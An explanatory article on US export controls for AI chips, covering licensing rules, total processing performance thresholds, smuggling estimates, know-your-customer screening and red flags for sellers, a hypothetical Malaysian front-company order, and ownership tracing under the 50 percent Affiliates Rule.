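# Know-your-customer screening for AI chip sales, and why it misses the networks behind buyers

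## How AI chips are sold and when a sale needs a licence

In the AI chip trade, know-your-customer screening means that a seller checks, before a sale, who the buyer is, who owns it, what it plans to use the chips for and where they will be kept. AI chips are processors that companies buy by the thousand to train and run large AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China and some other countries, because the same computing power can support weapons design, military intelligence and cyber-espionage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of these restrictions. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set out which goods need a government licence, and for which destinations, users and uses.

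When a seller applies for a licence, an official reviews the order before anything ships. If the rules require no licence, nobody in the US government approves the order in advance, so the seller has to screen it. Until 19 November 2026, most sales to Singapore and Malaysia needed no licence. Researchers and prosecutors suspect that both countries have been transit points for diversion, in which controlled goods go to a place, user or use other than the permitted one declared.

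### From the chip designer to the data center

Gigabyte spokesperson Vincent Liu said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one the Taiwanese company had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). Such a server's journey as far as Malaysia is ordinary. Nvidia designs the chip and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, to make it. Gigabyte buys the processors from Nvidia and builds them into servers, typically eight to a machine. A server maker then sells to a large customer directly, or to a distributor or reseller who finds the customer. The last buyer is often a cloud company, which puts the machine in its own building or in rented space in someone else's data center.

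Each contract in this chain usually covers only a seller and its direct customer. Nvidia has a contract with the server maker, the server maker with the reseller, and the reseller with the cloud company. Each seller knows enough about its own customer to send an invoice, but relies mostly on that customer for information about later parties. The data center operator can see the machines but had no part in the sale. The exceptions are mainly big orders. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by a research group that tracks AI hardware, mentions reports that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed bought partly from Nvidia directly, and describes a $120 million order large enough to trigger an on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

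The EAR have names for the parties and for the movements between them. Suppose a server maker in California sells to a reseller in Singapore, on behalf of a cloud company that will run the servers in rented space in Johor, Malaysia:

| Term | Meaning | In this order |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | The party in the United States that decides on and controls the shipment abroad | The California server maker |
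| Purchaser | The party abroad that contracts to buy the goods | The Singapore reseller |
| Intermediate consignee | An agent that handles delivery on the way, such as a freight forwarder | The forwarder in Singapore |
| Ultimate consignee | The principal party abroad that receives the goods | The cloud company |
| End user | The party that finally receives and uses the goods | The cloud company |
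| Re-export | A shipment from one foreign country to another | The cloud company sends the servers on to Thailand |
| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | The cloud company sells them to another firm in Johor |

One company can be listed on several of these lines. A front company is a legally registered company that buys for someone whose identity it conceals. It is typically listed as the end user while someone else gets the servers.

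A Chinese firm that rents time on the Johor servers over the internet appears nowhere in the table, since no goods move to it. Such remote access was generally legal so long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, as the chip-policy researcher Erich Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

Under the foreign direct product rule, the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) also cover advanced chips and servers that companies make abroad with US technology. Gigabyte, which ships from Taiwan, therefore has to ask the same licensing questions as an American seller.

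### Destination, user and use

Three things can trigger a licence requirement, and any one of them is enough.

Destination is the easiest factor to check. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's May 2025 *Trade Compliance Flash*, the strict controls applied to countries in Country Groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (US arms embargoes). China, which includes Hong Kong for export-control purposes, is in D:5. Singapore and Malaysia are in none of the three groups.

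A sale can need a licence because of who the user is, wherever the goods are going. Exports to foreign parties on BIS's Entity List need a licence, which BIS often refuses. Advanced chips are also subject to a headquarters test, which does not depend on any list of names. A sale needs a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau. Selling a server to a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore requires a licence, even though a Malaysian-owned company next door could buy the same server without one. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, points out in *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* that exporters cannot tell from the delivery address alone whether they need a licence.

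Use is the hardest of the three for an outsider to establish. A sale needs a licence if the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will go to certain end uses, such as work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. In May 2025 BIS warned that data centers might be renting computing power to Chinese customers who train models for such purposes. According to Miller & Chevalier, the warning could let BIS impute knowledge to companies in some cases.

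A seller can see the destination on the order, though the order may be false. The seller has to investigate to find out who the buyer's parent company is and what the chips will really be used for.

### 3A090, 4A090 and total processing performance

These rules apply only to chips and servers above a certain level of computing power. The US control list gives each kind of controlled item a code. Code 3A090 covers the advanced chips themselves, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Many AI servers are instead listed under codes such as 5A992.z, because they also contain encryption and the list already had an entry for that. The ".z" marks an encryption item that also meets the AI chip criteria.

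The measure of power is total processing performance (TPP):

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step of nearly all AI computation. The 2 in the formula is there because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on, and including it stops a chip's score from doubling just because its maker quotes the speed for shorter numbers. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, its score is the highest result among them.

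Take Nvidia's H200, which the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes as the best chip of Nvidia's previous "Hopper" generation. Its peak rate on 8-bit numbers is about 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is then 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. At 16 bits the chip runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, and the answer is the same. (Advertised speeds are sometimes double these, because they assume the chip can skip zeros. TPP leaves that shortcut out.)

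A data center chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter part of the entry, if its TPP is 4,800 or more. The H200 has more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more also falls under 3A090.a if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a designer could avoid the 4,800 threshold by splitting one large chip into several small ones and selling them as a set.

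TPP adds up across machines. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the newest rule includes a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for the computing power a data center may provide to Chinese-headquartered customers before its chips need a licence. That equals about 758 H200s, or some 95 eight-chip servers.

### The controls from October 2022 to November 2026

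BIS issued the first chip controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). According to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the revision took effect on 17 November 2023, covered more chips and countries, and aimed to close loopholes. The headquarters test also dates from 17 November 2023.

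In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere in the world. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS under the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The requirement stayed in the EAR, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

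Policy on sales to China itself changed several times over the same period. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits. The department relented in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and less powerful chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The change covers only exports from the United States, and re-exports and in-country transfers of the same chips still face a presumption of denial, as the law firm Baker McKenzie notes in *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. BIS may therefore license the shipment of an H200 from California to Shanghai, but would presumptively refuse a licence to ship the same chip from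 Johor. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November 2026.

The latest change is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026. It formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule, adds the data center control, and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil unless the recipient is part of a corporate group headquartered in the US.

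### Sales to Singapore and Malaysia before the new rule

For three years, an order from Singapore or Malaysia normally needed a licence only if the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a restricted country, or if the seller had some other reason to stop, such as a name on the Entity List or knowledge of a barred use. Some exporters apparently began to doubt the headquarters test after BIS shelved the AI Diffusion Rule, which had moved the test to a different part of the EAR. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, BIS wrote that the test still applied and that its decision not to enforce the rule covered only buyers outside Chinese and other restricted groups.

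In practice, this left the seller to decide whether a sale needed a licence. If a server maker concluded that its Malaysian customer had a Malaysian parent, it filed no application, and no licensing officer reviewed the evidence. BIS published advice on warning signs, and a seller who ignored them risked prosecution, but any prosecution would come after the chips had shipped.

A sale often faces only one check, but Malaysia has added another. Since 2025 it has required permits for shipping AI chips of US origin, and in October 2026 it announced that it had intercepted a $12.2 million shipment of servers (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). The servers were travelling from one Asian country to another under papers that listed them as electric components. The permit requirement did not deter the sender, but it gave officials another ground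 for stopping the goods. It takes effect at the border, long after the seller has approved the buyer.

### How many chips reach China

The most detailed recent estimate, from Epoch AI in April 2026, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, so a single newer chip can count as more than two. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of all AI computing power in China.

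Epoch's headline figure blends two estimates. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch lowers this number because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raises it to account for undiscovered cases. Its central guess is that about a quarter of diversion is discovered, which gives a median of 530,000. The second estimate starts from the grey market inside China, where journalists have counted sellers and asked about their stock. Epoch multiplies a range for the number of vendors (38 to 150 in 2024) by a range for what each sells in a year (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds an amount for buyers who bypass the market, which gives 700,000.

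Epoch's estimate depends heavily on judgment. Epoch based its detection rate partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it acknowledges that rates of 10% and 80% would give very different totals. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total for the first route, and no court has ruled on the allegations in either case. Grunewald reports that Nvidia has since said it located "substantially" all of the Megaspeed chips it had earlier failed to find. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that Megaspeed diverted nothing, so Nvidia's statement would lower the estimate but not invalidate it.

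Three estimates of AI chip smuggling are not independent of one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch took the structure of its grey-market model from that work, and the newsletter ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure when it later projected 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

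Trade statistics are a separate source of evidence on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Isabel Juniewicz examines this gap in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, published by Epoch in September 2026. The gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, for instance when they attribute goods in transit differently. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, instead counted only shipments it could document individually. It found 50, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, and it considers this almost certainly an understatement.

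Nvidia disagrees about the scale of chip smuggling, calling it "a drop in the bucket" in a response quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's AI computing power. That is small next to Nvidia's global business, but the same chips would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Grunewald puts the combined share at almost half after adding the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, though renting is different from smuggling and was mostly lawful.

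## Screening a buyer before the sale

BIS has described how to screen a buyer in two main documents. *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* of the EAR, which first appeared in 1996, covers exports of every kind. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers only AI chips and the servers that contain them. A seller that follows both will collect statements from the buyer, check names and addresses against government lists, look into the company's registration and history, and ask where the servers will run and for whom. It then looks for red flags, which are facts about an order that require it to inquire before going ahead. If it can resolve them, it makes the sale, and it keeps the records whether or not the sale goes ahead.

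### What a seller is supposed to know

How thoroughly a seller must investigate a buyer depends on what the law treats as knowledge. Under BIS's definition, a seller knows a fact if it is certain of it or has "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Investigators can infer that awareness if the seller consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided facts it could have learned.

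Unless there are red flags or the EAR expressly require more, a seller can rely on its customer's statements and copy them into its own export papers. BIS writes in the supplement that in such cases there is "no affirmative duty upon exporters to inquire, verify, or otherwise 'go behind'" those statements. The duty to inquire begins when the seller notices something abnormal.

BIS also tells sellers not to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from discussing the actual end use or destination. Such a policy would not protect the company, and BIS would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also treat an employee's knowledge as the firm's own. If a salesperson hears over dinner that the servers are really going to Shenzhen, the company may be liable even if its compliance department never heard about it.

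All this applies only to information that reaches the firm. A seller that asks its customers few questions sees few red flags. Turning information away is self-blinding, but for most goods a seller breaks no rule by not asking for it.

Under 2025 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an AI chip seller that can't determine where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters has a red flag for that reason alone, so it gains nothing by not asking. The guidance also lists seven due-diligence actions, which the law firm Crowell & Moring reads as expected for every new customer, with or without red flags. The actions are advisory, and skipping one doesn't in itself break the law, but Crowell & Moring warns that BIS could count a failure to update policies against a company. BIS went further in its November 2026 rule, which describes "robust due diligence" on customers as a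 requirement of the new data center control.

BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not" in the definition of knowledge, adding a test of what a reasonable person would have concluded, and creating a safe harbor, a set of conditions that would protect a seller who met them. Today's definition still uses "high probability", and the current guidance contains no safe harbor. A seller can therefore complete every step and still end up arguing with BIS about what it should have concluded from the answers.

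Relying on that argument can be expensive. On 28 July 2025 the US government announced a $140 million resolution with an exporter of chip-design software over exports to China. The resolution combined a guilty plea with a BIS settlement. Carlson (2025), in *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties*, points out that the settlement was based on what the exporter had reason to know as well as what it knew. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) expects BIS to build more cases this way and sees the chip guidance as groundwork for them.

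BIS can impose penalties for some violations on a strict-liability basis, so a company may have to pay for a violation it didn't know it was committing. Thea Kendler, a former BIS official now at the law firm Mayer Brown, made this point in Export Compliance Daily's *Former BIS Official Chip Guidance Signals Significant Increase in Compliance Expectations* (2025). A company can therefore be penalized for an honest mistake about who owns the buyer.

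### Statements from the buyer

Most of the file is what the buyer says about itself. BIS suggests that the seller obtain the customer's full name, address, website, line of business and role in the transaction, and a copy of the business licence if the customer is new. The customer should also say whether it will use the goods, stock them, resell them or rent out their computing power. A reseller should give the name and address of the next customer. The seller also needs the end user's name, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters of the customer and the end user, or of their ultimate parents.

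The customer also certifies that it won't send the chips on for military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction, and agrees to follow the EAR and pass the same obligations on to later buyers. A cloud company certifies that it isn't giving Chinese-headquartered customers access to the chips for training AI models. A named person signs and dates the form and gives their title, phone number and email address.

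The business licence is the only item that comes from someone other than the buyer, and it proves only that the company exists. The rest is still worth collecting because the EAR prohibit misrepresentation in export control documents, and a signed statement commits a named person to specific claims. BIS advises sellers to check the answers against one another for inconsistencies, such as a phone number from the wrong country. A customer's refusal to sign an attestation may itself be a red flag.

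In a weak version of this check, the seller accepts "AI computing" as the end use and a freight forwarder's warehouse as the installation address, then files the form because every field is filled in.

### Matching names and addresses against lists

The seller next compares the parties with the Consolidated Screening List, which combines several US government lists, including the Entity List, the Treasury Department's main sanctions list and the State Department's list of parties barred from the arms trade. BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, an older web version of the supplement, adds the Unverified List, which names parties whose good faith BIS could not establish in an end-use check. According to JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk*, BIS recommends a second search tool for a set of goods it especially wants to keep from Russia, which flags companies that have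 shipped such goods there.

A search for the exact name misses a lot, because companies abbreviate and people transliterate. Screening software typically removes punctuation and legal endings, such as "Co., Ltd." or the Malaysian "Sdn. Bhd.", and then scores how alike two names are. A simple method is to count the edits that turn one name into the other, where an edit means inserting, deleting or replacing one letter:

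**similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ letters in the longer name)**

A director on the Entity List might have the surname Zhang, which is the mainland Chinese spelling. The same surname often appears as Chang in Taiwan, Cheung in Hong Kong and Teoh in Malaysia.

| Name compared with "Zhang" | Edits | Similarity | Can it be the same surname? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang | 1 | 80% | Yes |
| Wang | 2 | 60% | No |
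| Zhao | 2 | 60% | No |
| Cheung | 3 | 50% | Yes |
| Teoh | 5 | 0% | Yes |

With a cut-off of 80%, the software finds Chang and raises no false alarms among these five. To catch Cheung, the seller has to lower the cut-off to 50%, which also flags everyone named Wang or Zhao, both very common surnames. No useful cut-off catches Teoh. Better software includes tables of equivalent spellings, which would solve this problem, but each added equivalent also flags more people who merely share a surname.

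Screening produces many false alarms because nearly everyone a seller screens is innocent. Suppose a seller checks 10,000 names a year and ten of them belong to listed parties. A strict search finds six of the ten and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others, which makes about 50 false alarms. A looser search finds nine and wrongly flags 5%, or about 500. The seller's staff have to work through some 450 more false alarms to find three more listed parties. (The figures are invented, but any search over mostly innocent names has this problem.) A tired reviewer who has cleared 200 people named Wang in a week may well clear a listed one by mistake. BIS cautions that automated screening may not be enough and that manual review may be necessary, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of its due diligence advice.

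BIS treats it as a red flag if a customer's address is the same as, or similar to, that of a listed party. But hundreds of small, mostly unrelated companies may be registered at a single office tower, so a match means little until someone finds out whether the two firms share a room, phone number or director.

A careless seller searches for the purchaser's English name once, when it opens the account. A careful seller screens every party to the order, including the directors, the forwarder and the data center, in the original script as well as in English, and repeats the search before each shipment because the lists change. Even the careful search finds only parties that the government has already listed, so it misses a company formed too recently to have been listed.

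### The company's past and the data center

BIS advises sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated, and gives the example of a company incorporated after October 2022, when the chip controls began. The seller should also check who owns the customer and whether its line of business fits the order. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS also wants closer scrutiny of a new customer that suddenly places a large order for sophisticated equipment, is a reseller, or appears in no online business directory. A customer whose website names Entity List companies among its clients also deserves closer scrutiny.

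Good evidence about a buyer is hard to produce just for the sale, such as audited accounts from earlier years or statements from former suppliers that the seller finds and calls itself. A registry extract and a website are weak evidence because a company can get both within weeks. BIS suggests comparing the English version of a buyer's website with the versions in other languages, since they may describe different businesses.

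Sellers can also check the data center where the servers will run, since few places have enough electricity and cooling to run AI servers in quantity. BIS recommends getting a written attestation from the data center that the end user is authorised to operate there and that the site has the infrastructure for the type of server ordered. It considers a site visit or the use of an independent auditor best practice. Data centers of 10 megawatts or more merit extra scrutiny because they could give a Chinese developer access to many chips at once.

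It is harder to establish who will use the servers, and until recently the answer often made no legal difference. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing capacity over the cloud was not subject to the EAR. That changed in November 2026 with the 12,000,000 TPP limit on serving Chinese-headquartered customers. Morrison Foerster adds that the limit applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to work as one, so a seller that asks about only one building may get an accurate answer but miss the combined capacity of the linked sites.

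The 10-megawatt mark now looks too high for this purpose. An eight-GPU H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the 95 or so servers that make up 12,000,000 TPP would need a little under 1 megawatt, plus cooling. A data center could exceed the new limit at a tenth of the size that BIS singled out in 2025.

A cloud company can attest to its present customers and its plans, but its customers can change, and the seller's check covers only what the seller knew at the time of the sale. If the data center later starts supplying Chinese-headquartered companies above the limit, its owner or operator has to get a licence. BIS has started to shift some of the screening to the recipient. Its January 2026 rule on chip licences for China, published in the Federal Register, requires the ultimate consignee to use its own "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised users from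 getting remote access.

### Red flags in an AI chip order

The January 2026 version of the supplement had 29 standing red flags, many of them about chip factories or military parts. The 2025 guidance adds eleven for AI chips. The flags that matter most to a server maker fall into five groups. The right-hand column lists the flags that require the seller to look at someone other than the buyer.

| Group | Facts about the buyer or the order | Facts about other parties |
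|---|---|---|
| Company history | The buyer got no advanced chips before October 2022, or far more since; it has little business background or online presence | Its senior managers overlap with those of an Entity List company; it wants a product that the seller designed for a customer now on the list |
| Address | The installation site is unknown; a large order goes to a home, a law office or a virtual office | The address matches or resembles that of a listed party |
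| Payment | The buyer offers cash for a very expensive item that would normally involve financing | None |
| Data center capacity | The data center can't confirm that it has the power, cooling or space | The cloud company can't confirm that its users are not headquartered in China |
| Shipping | Delivery dates are vague, the route is odd, or the buyer declines routine installation | The consignee is a forwarder, mail center or other firm with no use for so many chips |

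Taken literally, BIS's two flags on past purchases cover most of the market. A company founded after October 2022 has no earlier purchases, and a cloud company that did buy chips before then has probably bought many more since, because demand for AI computing has grown so much. The seller therefore nearly always has a duty to inquire and is seldom permitted to take the word of a new buyer of AI servers. But the flags don't help the seller tell buyers apart, because they apply to almost all of them.

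None of the eleven new flags or seven due-diligence actions from BIS concerns money, and the flag about cash comes from the old general list. BIS doesn't suggest that a chip seller ask where a start-up got $20 million, or whether the company paying the invoice is the one that placed the order. Banks routinely ask such questions, and leaving them out is odd for goods this expensive.

Some flags do direct the seller to look beyond the buyer. If a distributor orders equipment that it would never use itself, the supplement indicates that the seller should resolve any uncertainty about the real owner or user before the sale, and it specifically mentions advanced computing items. The flag about overlapping managers is meant to catch companies that reappear under a new name after BIS has listed them. Another flag would require a seller that knows of an owner on the Entity List to determine the size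 of that owner's share, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027.

Nearly all of these checks compare the buyer with a party that is already on a list or has a known Chinese headquarters, and none compares one unlisted customer with another. If three new customers in three countries share a director and a freight forwarder, the seller can approve all three orders without comparing their files.

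### Resolving a flag and deciding

When a seller finds a red flag, it inquires and then, in BIS's description, reviews all the information again to see whether it can explain or justify the suspicious facts. If it can, it may proceed with the sale. If it can't and sells anyway, it risks being found to have had "knowledge" in the legal sense. It can instead refuse the order, or submit the information to BIS, usually as a licence application, and wait.

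BIS doesn't define what counts as an adequate explanation for a red flag, and this is probably where screening varies most between sellers. Suppose a buyer has given a virtual office as its address. The seller could formally clear the flag with an email in which the buyer says it works remotely. A lease for the data center space would be better evidence, and confirmation from the landlord, through a phone number the seller found independently, would be better still, because it depends less on the buyer's own word.

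BIS wants responsible senior officials to evaluate this information. A salesperson is the person most likely to have noticed a red flag, but shouldn't be the one to decide it is harmless when a commission depends on the sale.

The seller generally has to keep its export records for five years. A thorough record contains the search results, the seller's questions, the answers, and the reason for clearing each flag. A folder of signed forms with no evidence that anyone read them is a poor record, and could help a prosecutor if the forms contradict each other. Old records also matter for past sales. In its May 2026 guidance on the headquarters test, BIS drew attention to voluntary self-disclosure, which Greenberg Traurig reads as a possible sign that BIS expects exporters to review past transactions.

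Sellers have considerable freedom in how they turn all this into a procedure. BIS wrote in 2025 that its suggestions were not meant to replace certifications that companies had already found to work. Nvidia's effort seems to depend on the size of the order, judging by the site inspection that a $120 million purchase reportedly triggered. The company also warned customers in November 2026 that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits under the new rule, according to *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026). BIS recommends that sellers give a similar notice before doing business with anyone. Such a notice will inform an honest customer, but it gives the seller no information about who the customer is.

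### An invented order from Malaysia

Suppose that in September 2026 a server maker in California gets an order for 64 servers, each with eight H200s, from Example Cloud Sdn. Bhd., a company registered in Kuala Lumpur that March. At an assumed $300,000 per server, the order is worth $19.2 million. The 512 chips have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 8.1 million, and the servers would draw about 640 kilowatts.

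In this invented case, Example Cloud is a front company, and most of the servers are meant for a buyer in China, but the seller doesn't know that. The licence requirement for Malaysia isn't in force yet, so the seller screens the order itself.

| Check | What the seller finds | How it reads the result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and end use | A complete form, signed by the director; Example Cloud will rent computing power to Malaysian businesses | Plausible |
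| Government lists | No match for the company, its director, its address or the forwarder | Clear |
| Registration | A genuine business licence; one shareholder, a Malaysian citizen | No Chinese parent |
| Business history | No earlier purchases, no accounts, a new website | Red flags |
| Data center | An 8-megawatt site in Johor attests that Example Cloud may operate there and that it can run this type of server | Clear |
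| Cloud users | Example Cloud attests that it won't train AI models for Chinese-headquartered customers | Clear |
| Payment | A deposit by bank transfer from a Singapore company that the director calls an investor | No flag, because it isn't cash |
| Shipping | Direct to the data center, by an ordinary route | Clear |

The seller can't ignore the business history, so it asks the director about it. The director replies that Example Cloud is a start-up and sends a business plan, with forecasts of demand for AI in Malaysia and letters of interest from two local firms. This explains all three flags, because a six-month-old company would have no earlier purchases, no accounts and a new website. The compliance officer writes "new market entrant, explanation accepted" in the file, and the order goes ahead.

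The seller's decision to approve the buyer is understandable. Many real cloud companies are new, and an honest one would have produced much the same papers, so the papers are little help in telling honest buyers from fronts. Suppose one in twenty buyers of this kind is a front, and that honest buyers and fronts can each produce such papers 95% of the time. Then one in twenty of the buyers who pass is still a front, and the seller has learned nothing about whether a particular buyer is one.

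The order is also small enough to avoid special attention. The Johor site is below 10 megawatts. Even if all 512 chips had gone there to serve Chinese customers, they would have stayed under the 12,000,000 TPP limit that came in two months later, unless the site was already supplying such customers with other chips.

If the seller had also asked the data center how much power Example Cloud has contracted for, and for how long, the answer would have stopped the sale. The attestation that BIS recommends covers the type of server, but not the number of servers or whether the customer has reserved room for them. The operator in Johor signed it truthfully, because the building can run H200 servers and Example Cloud is a tenant. But Example Cloud rents 40 kilowatts, month to month, which is enough for four servers. It has no place to run the other 60, which are worth $18 million.

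That answer is a new red flag, and "we are a start-up" doesn't explain it. If the director says more space is on the way, the seller can ask for the signed lease and hold the shipment until the lease arrives. If there is no lease, the seller has to refuse the order or take it to BIS.

An operator may decline to discuss a tenant's contract, although the seller can make the tenant's consent a condition of sale. Even if the operator answers, a front company with enough money could rent the full 640 kilowatts and pass screening again, with stronger evidence in its file. To detect this, the seller would have to identify the investor in Singapore or count the servers on site after delivery.

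If Example Cloud had placed the same order after the new rule took effect, the seller would have had to apply for a licence. The official reviewing the application might have had intelligence about the director or the investor that no seller could get. Otherwise the application would have rested largely on the same form, business licence and attestation from Johor.

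## Tracing who owns and controls the buyer

In the hypothetical order from Malaysia, the seller recorded that Example Cloud had no Chinese parent because its only shareholder was a Malaysian citizen. Many corporate buyers are harder to check because they have several owners, some of which are companies with owners of their own. The seller has to trace each holding upward before it knows whether the sale needs a licence.

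### Headquarters and ultimate parent

To apply the headquarters test, the seller has to establish whether the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a restricted country.

A company's managers may run it from far outside the place where it is registered. Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud group, is registered in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in Hangzhou, so a seller that checked only the register would place it in the Caribbean. Better evidence of where a company is run includes where its senior executives work, where its board meets, and what address it gives its auditors and tax authorities. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the seller can check these details in its annual report in a few minutes. If it is private, the seller has to rely much more on what the company says about itself.

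Some cases are hard to judge even with good evidence. The online retailer Shein started in Nanjing and now lists Singapore as its headquarters, though much of its workforce is still in China. An AI chip seller with a buyer like this would have to decide how to weigh the declared headquarters against the place where most of the work happens.

To find the ultimate parent, the seller gets the buyer's list of shareholders, then the list for each shareholder that is a company, and so on until it reaches a person, a government, or a listed company that nobody controls. It then compares the result with the ownership chart the buyer supplied. Suppose a Singapore holding company owns all of a Malaysian buyer, and a company in the British Virgin Islands owns 80% of the Singapore one. Anyone can buy a list of shareholders in Malaysia or Singapore, but lists in the British Virgin Islands are generally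 closed to the public. Unless the buyer provides documents for the British Virgin Islands company, the seller can't determine where the ultimate parent has its headquarters, which BIS treats as a red flag in itself.

The wording of the test sets no ownership percentage. A company that owns 80% of another is plainly its parent, but if three companies each own a third, there may be no parent. A person also doesn't count as a parent company. If a Chinese citizen personally owns a Malaysian firm and runs it from Kuala Lumpur, the firm has a Malaysian headquarters and no parent in China under the test's wording.

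### The 50 percent rule for affiliates of listed companies

On 30 September 2025, BIS published what exporters call the Affiliates Rule, which uses an ownership percentage for a different purpose. Until then, Entity List restrictions applied to the company BIS had named, and a subsidiary with its own legal identity could often keep buying. BIS modelled the rule on one the Treasury Department had long used for sanctions, according to *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), a client update from the law firm Thompson Hine. The rule also covered affiliates of companies on the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list of buyers with military ties.

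The rule restricts any company that is at least 50% owned by listed companies, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) explained when it first suspended the rule. The ownership can be direct or indirect, and the holdings of several listed owners are added together. A company restricted only because of its owners also counts as a restricted owner of other companies.

In the first example, two listed companies own 30% and 25% of a buyer, and a Malaysian family owns the other 45%. The rule applies to the buyer because the listed companies' combined stake is 55%, which is above the 50% threshold. A seller that looked only for a majority shareholder would have missed this, because no single shareholder owns more than half and the largest is the family.

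In the second, a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, and the holding company owns 50% of the buyer. Multiplying the two gives the listed company's economic share of the buyer:

**0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, or 25%**

The seller applies the 50% threshold to each ownership link in turn, rather than multiplying the stakes together. The holding company is 50% owned by a listed company, so it is restricted. The buyer is 50% owned by the holding company, so it is restricted too, even though the listed company's economic share of it is only 25%. A company at the end of a third 50% link would also be restricted, with the listed company's share down to 12.5%.

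| Holdings in the buyer | Listed companies' economic share | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Two listed companies own 30% and 25% | 55% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 50% of a holding company that owns 50% of the buyer | 25% | Yes |
| A listed company owns 49% of a holding company that owns all of the buyer | 49% | No |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 19% | 49% | No |

Oddly, in the second and third rows, a listed company with a quarter of the economic interest brings the buyer under the rule, while one with almost half does not. With a fixed threshold, two sellers with the same ownership chart will reach the same answer, which the headquarters test does not guarantee. But anyone designing a company's ownership also knows the threshold and can keep stakes below it.

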